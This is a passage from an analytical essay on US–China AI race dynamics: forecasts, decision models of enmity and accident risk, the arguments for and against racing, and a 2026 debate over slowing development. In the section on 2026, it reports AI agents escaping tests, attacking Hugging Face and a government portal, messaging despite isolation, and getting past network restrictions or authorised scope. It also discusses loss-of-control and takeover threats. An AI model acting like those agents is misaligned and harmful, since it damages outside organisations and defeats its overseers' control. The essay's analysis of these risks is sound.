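The 2023 forecasts date from weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviewed the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to be settled. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

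These errors weaken any sceptical argument that relied on AI advancing slowly, but they don't affect the argument that killing everyone would be very hard. They also don't show which group was better at judging existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and a person's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimate of existential risk.

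AI progress also outpaced the forecasts in later surveys of a different group, the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was 5 of 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so the jump is less impressive than it sounds.

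By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the panel no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact by 2040 had risen about twice as much as the experts'. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median forecast for its arrival was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

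The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, found a similar pattern for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These last two figures cover only experts, so they do not show whether the two groups still disagree about the worst outcomes.

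### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out a disagreement like the one in 2023. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and revise them rationally as they learn. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

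Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each privately runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time. One gets a positive result and raises her estimate to 80%, and the other gets a negative result and lowers his to 20%. When they tell each other their new estimates, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, so both doctors return to 50%.

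The forecasters of 2023 started from different priors. Someone who expects slow change and someone who thinks of the fate of the large mammals can read the same evidence, agree about how strong it is and remain far apart. Suppose both groups agree that an alarming event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and then it happens. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics should raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to about 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to about 71%, which widens the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

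*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of identical priors doubtful in practice, and adds that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. The theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other reasons correctly. Some participants in 2023 thought the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong, so they had little reason to treat that group's forecasts as evidence.

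The theorem is only about probabilities. Ruth and Karl could meet all its conditions, agree on the probability of every event and still have enmities of 0.1 and 0.3. People who believe in moral facts could also assign probabilities to moral claims, and the theorem would cover those, but two people who agreed on them could still differ in how much they cared about those claims.

### Telling the disagreements apart

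The forecasters in the 2023 study had weeks to talk, moderators to help them and no AI project to defend, although some worked on AI safety. Officials in a race have less time, keep some of their evidence secret and may gain by misstating the danger. They are even less likely than these forecasters to agree on a probability, so rivals may rarely accept the same facts and differ only in their values.

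But they don't need to agree on an exact figure if all their estimates fall on the same side of their thresholds. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. That is right for someone whose threshold is below 1%, and for Karl, who would go ahead in both cases, but not for Ruth, whose threshold is 10%.

The study's forecasts cover catastrophes from any AI, whoever builds it, so they are not estimates of one side's accident risk. But suppose Ruth puts her own side's accident risk at 20%, Karl puts it at 0.12%, and both think the rival's project is safe. Ruth wants to yield, Karl wants to go ahead, and they will probably argue about the probability. An interviewer could ask each of them what they would do if the other's figure were right. Ruth would go ahead at 0.12%, so her advice depends on the probability. Karl would go ahead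 even at 20%, so convincing him of Ruth's estimate would not change his advice. An interviewer who spoke only to Ruth would overestimate how far better evidence could resolve the disagreement.

The interviewer could then tell each person how dangerous to assume the rival's project is, and ask for the highest accident risk at which they would still go ahead. Otherwise the answers are hard to compare, because people who are equally hostile to the rival will accept more risk if they think its project is dangerous.

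Asking separately what the rival would do after winning helps distinguish political from evaluative disagreement. Suppose Ruth sees a 20% chance that the rival would impose a permanent tyranny, which she considers half as bad as catastrophe, while Karl sees a 30% chance and considers tyranny just as bad as catastrophe. This gives them their usual thresholds of 10% and 30%. Ruth's threshold would rise to 15% if she accepted Karl's forecast, and Karl's would fall to 20% if he accepted hers. The remaining gap would be 15 points in the first case and 10 in the second, but Karl's threshold would be twice Ruth's in both, so the ratio measures their evaluative disagreement better than the gap does.

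Hypothetical questions can also mislead. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a question about what would happen if new AI regulation took effect could be read in two ways. A forecaster might consider only what the regulation would do, or might also take it as a sign that AI had become alarming enough for governments to act. Similarly, an official asked to imagine a 20% accident risk may assume that the rival's project is dangerous too, and therefore name a higher threshold.

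Some people may also be unwilling to give a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others, so the share of sides with a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. An official might similarly say that the evidence firmly supports a 1% accident risk but cannot exclude 25%. Ruth's threshold lies between those figures, so her decision would depend on how she treats ignorance, which is separate from how much she dreads the rival.

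### Surveys that ask part of this

No published survey appears to have asked the same experts or officials both what level of risk would make them stop and what they expect a rival to do if it wins, although a little-known or private one may exist. Several surveys have asked only for political forecasts. For example, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, mostly from North America, to a Council on Foreign Relations survey in the spring of 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected rules for AI in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make them more coherent.

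In another survey, by the Atlantic Council, around 450 geopolitics experts forecast a stronger and more aggressive China over the next decade, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026). That forecast is relevant to enmity, but an expert who expects more aggression could still think Chinese dominance would be far less bad than losing control of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closer, because the same people forecast both catastrophe and political change. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast concerns domestic tyranny more than a rival's conduct, and the institute did not ask how much accident risk the experts would accept to prevent either.

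## The American case for winning the AI race, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, American investors, researchers, company heads and officials argued that the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does. Some wanted to go ahead even though they thought people might lose control of the technology, while others did not believe in that danger. Their reasons for wanting to win also differed, and not all of them depended on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

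### What the advocates argued

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. He thought the Chinese government saw AI purely as a way to control people and would spread it abroad through its phone networks, loans and consumer apps. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023), he called for the "absolute global dominance" of American and Western AI and summed up his strategy as "We win, they lose". But Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone, so he was not accepting a risk of catastrophe to stop China. If there is no risk of an accident, even very slight enmity toward a rival is enough reason to go first.

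Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did take the danger seriously. He made a much fuller case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, a process known as an intelligence explosion, and then to produce a century of military progress in under ten years. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

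Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive and might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. The Gulf War is weak evidence for this claim about nuclear weapons because Iraq had none. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence.

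Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police could rule forever. He admitted that he did not know what China's leaders intended and that they might behave responsibly, but he opposed them because permanent tyranny was possible. He said he valued democracy because he did not know which values were right and wanted a society that could correct its mistakes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an alliance of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains, the allies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. They would then use the economic benefits of AI and the threat of a superior military to draw other countries towards democracy. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the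 upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. A year earlier, he had told an interviewer that the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation, including one caused by misuse of AI or wars over it, might be 10% to 25%.

That July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people who wanted a more democratic world had to plan for it while democracies were still ahead. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* lists his proposed policies, including investment in cybersecurity and infrastructure, and clear export rules.

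In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race for AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman wrote the next month that the idea had not yet changed policy much. Most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

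The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and described victory as "imperative" for the United States and its allies. But the plan is largely about having the biggest AI industry and setting global standards. This is not a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, because it has no finish line. A country that loses market share can win it back, so avoiding that loss would be a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction.

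### Tyranny, care and lead time

Advocates of racing often combine three arguments that depend on different claims.

| Argument | Claim | Does it need enmity above 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | The rival would use its victory to dominate others | Yes |
| Care | Our project is less likely to cause a catastrophe than theirs | No |
| Lead time | A long lead would let us slow down to work on safety | No |

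The argument that the more cautious country should win the race applies even to someone who doesn't otherwise care who wins. If the American project has a 10% risk of an accident and the Chinese project has a 20% risk, that person should want the Americans to go first. Aschenbrenner used this argument when he warned that China might steal American AI systems and then overtake the United States by being less cautious.

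Whether the American project would be safer depends on who runs it. Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing AI dominance but has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. They note that in early 2025 it set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, a group that included most of those working on AI.

Aschenbrenner's argument also relied heavily on lead time. He thought a two-month lead would leave no room for safety, but a two-year lead would let the United States pause for perhaps six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research. The 2013 model of an AI race partly supports him, since a leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions and still win.

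But the leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and the more the argument from tyranny makes officials dread the rival's victory, the less willing they will be. Suppose an American project could go ahead now with a 30% accident risk. Waiting six months would lower the risk to 20% but give China a 20% chance of finishing first, with a 30% accident risk in its own project. Going ahead now is worth 0.70. Waiting is worth 0.74 to Karl, whose enmity is 0.3, so he waits. It is worth only 0.67 to an official with an enmity of 0.8, who goes ahead.

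Talk of permanent victory may also frighten the rival into taking more risks. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader that is only slightly ahead has to cut its precautions as the follower's enmity rises. Hopes of an "eternal 1991" could raise that enmity.

Aschenbrenner wanted to reassure China, but only after it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of weapons. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that promise, because by then the United States would be strong enough to break it.

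### Laboratories that distrusted each other

Founders of AI companies have reasoned similarly about each other. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. Altman did not say whether he expected Google to be careless with AI or to misuse it.

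In September 2017, two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk to say they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk's plans for controlling OpenAI might let him become a dictator too. They were applying the argument from tyranny to individuals instead of governments.

Anthropic's founders had a reason closer to the argument from care. According to Transformer, they left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them.

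A new laboratory can make the race more dangerous even if it is more careful than the existing ones, because it adds competition. Suppose the existing laboratories have a 20% accident risk, and the new one has a 10% risk and a one-in-three chance of winning. If the others don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 17%. If the extra competition adds 5 percentage points to every laboratory's risk, the overall risk rises to about 22%. The new laboratory's founders therefore need to know how their competitors will react, as well as how careful they will be themselves.

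### "Better dead than Red" in an AI race

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that the reasoning behind "Better dead than Red" could return. The three wrote that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They compared this gamble, if several powers took it, to a global game of Russian roulette.

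Officials could accept such a risk without believing anything as extreme as the slogan. Karl, with an enmity of only 0.3, would accept a risk of nearly 30% if the rival's project were safe. The danger also grows with the number of powers that accept the risk. If two powers each run an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%, and with three powers it is about 39%.

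Schmidt and Wang had both helped promote the race. Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In January 2025 Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Their warning is more persuasive because critics cannot easily accuse them of ignoring the threat from China.

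The three wanted states to deter each other from building superintelligence, so their plan did not rely on trusting China either. They called it mutually assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project through sabotage or cyberattacks, or by bombing its data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is worth the danger. It works only if both sides already believe the threat, and a mistaken strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary.

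### Why critics think racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the main premises of the case for racing, so their argument does not depend on a more favourable view of the Chinese government. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished.

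They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, the Americans might keep the project secret, or China might believe it could still win. But the case for racing depends on governments understanding the stakes, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. China would believe it could still win only if the race were close, so the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety would give China its strongest reason to attack.

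Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would do so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear power over research that appears harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

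Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about loss of control. An AI system powerful enough to defeat another superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Anyone who justifies racing by its military advantage must therefore accept that an accident could be extremely serious.

Aschenbrenner rejected the alternative mainly because he thought no treaty would hold. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating only briefly. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that the economy would not depend on such a project. They argue that inspections have worked under these conditions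 before. Better algorithms could weaken this reply by letting a country build dangerous systems with less equipment. Better inspection methods could settle this technical dispute without changing anyone's view of China.

### A prisoner's dilemma, changed step by step

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, then change its payoffs one at a time. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation.

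| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race included | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the winner's power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects five kinds of catastrophe: an AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving the alignment problem would prevent only the takeover. Racing could also make alignment harder. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. Safety researchers do need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, as advocates of racing argue, but they would also need time to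 use them.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner may not gain lasting power over the loser. An AI system might easily defeat today's technology but not a system only slightly behind it. A lead may also be hard to keep if rivals can steal the technology. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can stop the most determined government spies. Aschenbrenner also thought their security was terrible and wanted them to improve it urgently.

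After these two changes, racing is still never worse than holding back. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The argument against racing therefore depends heavily on the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because states could cooperate on safety and reduce the risk of war. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is an illustration rather than an estimate.

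Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than the rival's domination. If a race between both sides were worse for the state than being dominated, it would do better to give way to a rival that raced, as in Russell's game of Chicken. The decision would then depend on enmity again.

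### Companies and the story of a Chinese race

American companies began to use competition with China as an argument soon after the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. Transformer reports that he told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors.

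Companies that sold AI to the military also gained from the argument that America had to win the AI race. Scale AI and Palantir, a data analysis company, pressed for more spending on military AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. It reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

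These interests are a good reason to check the claims but do not make them false. Someone who sincerely expected a race would also invest in the companies likely to profit from it. Some people who promoted the story also did not sell AI. An article in Transformer traces the 2022 American restrictions on chip exports to China partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. The article draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusions.

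### Was China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, examined the claim that China was racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. He found no support for it in Chinese public statements or the available evidence about investment, and concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025 governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. A serious race would probably have ended much of this openness. The United States did not consistently act as if it were racing either, since it later allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

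However, some Chinese statements and investments suggest that China is pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In February 2025, the technology company Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Chinese government also put 344 billion yuan into a fund for the chip industry in 2024, though chips have many uses besides AI.

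The Chinese government was less focused on superintelligence than some Chinese companies were. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aimed to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and the government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 did not require being first to AGI. But the companies' ambitions still matter, because American companies were pursuing AGI long before their government took much interest, and the Chinese government could decide to support its own companies later. The public evidence up to 2025 suggests that some Chinese companies wanted to build superintelligence, but not that the state had organised a race to get there first.

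This weakens the claim that the United States had to race because China was already racing. It does not refute Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that China would become a formidable competitor "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If Chinese leaders read that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, and that the United States intends to be first, they have a new reason to race.

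The size of this effect could determine whether the United States should race. Suppose American officials think there is an 80% chance that China will race whatever the United States does. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, racing is then worth 1.4 and holding back 1.0, so the United States should race. If American restraint would lower the chance of a Chinese race to 50%, holding back is worth 2.5 and becomes the better choice, even if officials still think a Chinese victory would be just as bad.

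## The dispute over slowing AI development in 2026

Until 2026, Americans debating whether to race China were mostly arguing about dangers nobody had yet seen. That summer, AI systems escaped from tests and broke into real organisations. By September the heads of several American AI companies wanted to slow down, but President Trump and his officials did not. People on both sides said China must not take the lead, so their reactions help show whether stronger evidence of danger changes the minds of people who fear a rival's victory.

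### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It also found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

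The incidents showed that companies could lose control of their systems during tests, but not how large the accident risk, r, was. They involved only American companies, but someone who thought Chinese companies were no more careful would raise their estimates of both r and q, the rival's accident risk.

### Those who wanted to slow down

At the end of July, before METR published its findings, employees of AI companies published an open letter in favour of pacing AI development. The writer Jasmine Sun said on *ModelTalk*, a podcast from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, that concern escalated from then on. People who were already angry about data centres began to worry about uncontrolled AI too.

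On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei wanted companies to have enough time to improve their safeguards and let independent evaluators check them, but did not want to halt training. He proposed that evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments eventually coordinate worldwide.

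Amodei added the condition that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, because beyond that point Chinese projects could overtake them and endanger national security. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which he thought could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The following day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

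His enmity toward the Chinese government, e, was apparently still high when he called for a slower pace. In January he had written that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and had named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. It is less clear whether his estimate of r had risen, since he had already put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25% in 2023. The summer's events may instead have convinced him that other companies and the public would now accept restraint. His proposal also doesn't show that he would ever let China go first, because he wanted to use up only part of the lead.

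Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. He named two main risks. One is that people might lose control of AI, which concerns r. The other is that one person or company might gain too much power, which concerns who wins. That second risk applies to American companies as much as to China, so his naming it reveals little about how bad he thinks a Chinese victory would be.

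OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI then shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

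These pauses delayed products, so they are stronger evidence of concern than an essay. They are only weak evidence that the companies felt little enmity, because a company that dreaded a Chinese victory could still give up a few weeks of a six-month lead. OpenAI also had a narrower reason to stop, since a company whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits and new laws.

Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in 2025 that America must win the "AI war", published an essay on 22 November as Meta's chief AI officer. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He had already co-written a warning about loss of control in March 2025, so this was mostly a change of emphasis.

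### Those who did not

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a political claim that the first country to succeed will keep its advantage. It involves no judgment of how bad a Chinese victory would be, and someone attracted only by the size of the prize could make the same claim. In November he gave a reason to go ahead that applies whoever the rival is, telling Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

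Trump also seems to think that r is low. He told other leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and according to *ModelTalk*, he dismissed the September campaign as a conspiracy. If r is low enough, even Ruth, with an enmity of 0.1, would go ahead, so Trump's opposition to slowing down is weak evidence of high enmity.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The first claim is about the size of the US lead, and the second is about the risk of catastrophe. He did not say whether he would accept a slowdown that preserved the lead.

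Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued both before and after the break-ins that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said that China was "trailing substantially". In September he wanted companies to be accountable for what they built while still staying ahead. In November he added that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. His claim about the source of attacks is partly about q, or at least about Chinese misuse of AI, but it is false as a general statement because American AI agents had carried out the summer's best-known attacks.

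Although the administration refused to slow AI development, it was willing to delay a release when it faced a specific danger. In the spring Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model capable of serious cyberattacks. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, the host quoted the analyst Dean Ball as saying that the government now had a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for the most advanced models. The host added that the government had taken another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, offline.

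### How Beijing read the argument

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several Chinese commentators who saw little difference between Amodei and Trump and thought both sides wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a country in the lead wants everyone else to slow down once staying ahead becomes harder. He predicted that no company would really slow down. OpenAI had already paused some training by then, but too briefly to disprove his prediction.

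The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wanted to slow American companies and restrict China's chips at the same time. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If chip controls raise the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raise China's enmity from 0.2 to 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A longer lead therefore does not make the race safer if it raises the follower's enmity enough.

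Official Chinese statements were more guarded. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate on 14 September by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In July, Xi Jinping had told an AI conference that AI must always remain under human control, as quoted in a ChinaTalk article also called *China's Mythos Moment*. In these statements, neither man said whether China would slow down if the United States did.

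China has slowed its own companies before. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Since then, most compliance work has concerned political and social content. This shows that Beijing can delay AI when it sees a threat to its own control, but not that it would see losing control of AI as such a threat.

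| Actor | Main terms in dispute | What public words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | r and the size of the lead | Whether any accident risk would make him let China go first |
| Altman | r | How bad he thinks a Chinese victory would be |
| Trump | r, and whether victory is permanent | Whether he fears China's success or wants the prize |
| Johnson | The size of the lead, and r | Whether he would accept a slowdown that kept the lead |
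| Bessent | q and the size of the lead | What accident risk he expects from American companies |
| Chinese officials | American motives | Whether China would slow down too |

### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

Slowing down differs from yielding in that it lowers one's own accident risk but creates only some chance that the rival will overtake. Suppose a slowdown would cut the American accident risk from 15% to 5%, while China's stays at 15%. Continuing at full speed is worth 0.85. Slowing down is worth 0.95 if the United States stays ahead and 0.85 × (1 − e) if China overtakes it, where e is enmity. For Karl, whose enmity is 0.3, slowing down is better if the chance of losing the lead is below 28%.

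Now suppose new evidence raises the full-speed risk to 25% in both countries, while a careful American project would still run a 5% risk. The table shows how high the chance of losing the lead can be before slowing down becomes the worse choice, assuming the United States would certainly stay ahead at full speed.

| Enmity (e) | Full-speed risk of 15% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Ruth) | 54% | 73% |
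| 0.3 (Karl) | 28% | 47% |
| 1 | 11% | 21% |

Evidence that raises r and q equally doesn't affect the decision when the only choice is who goes first, but it does affect whether to slow down, because slowing down removes part of the danger. Even an official who considers a Chinese victory as bad as catastrophe should slow down if the chance of losing the lead is small enough.

In December, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect America's lead over China. It put China six to seven months behind, based on the research group Epoch's comparison of model release dates. The author would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

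China would be further behind if it could not learn from American models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks China makes up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, but this estimate is based on limited evidence, including experiments with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. IFP suspects that China gains somewhat more in total, because companies that are behind can also buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, copy proven techniques and steal secrets.

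The analysis considers two ways American companies could slow down. If they kept building models but held each one back for longer, Chinese companies would wait longer to learn from it, and the true gap between the two countries' companies would probably stay the same and might even widen. If American companies instead limited their computing power or their use of AI to automate research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. The author concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first making a deal with China.

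The second conclusion is based on the fact that each further improvement requires several times more computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months. Halving American computing power would then cut the 13-month lead to just under ten months. If China still recovered half the lead through distillation, it would be about five months behind instead of six and a half. If it still recovered the full six and a half months, it would be about three months behind.

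David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, started from an estimate of the US lead similar to ChinaTalk's but reached the opposite conclusion. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He and ChinaTalk disagree about how quickly a slowdown would use up that lead, which researchers can study without settling how bad a Chinese victory would be. One important uncertainty is whether AI will soon speed up AI research so much that the first company to reach that point pulls away from the rest. If so, a three-month lead could be worth far less than half as much as a six-month lead.

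The gap was also changing for other reasons. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In November the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. IFP estimates that such rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the same arithmetic, losing both would set China back a little under three months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

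A wider lead over Chinese companies gives American companies more room to slow down. It also makes holding back releases less useful, because Chinese companies that can no longer learn from American models lose nothing when releases are delayed.

### What the governments and companies agreed

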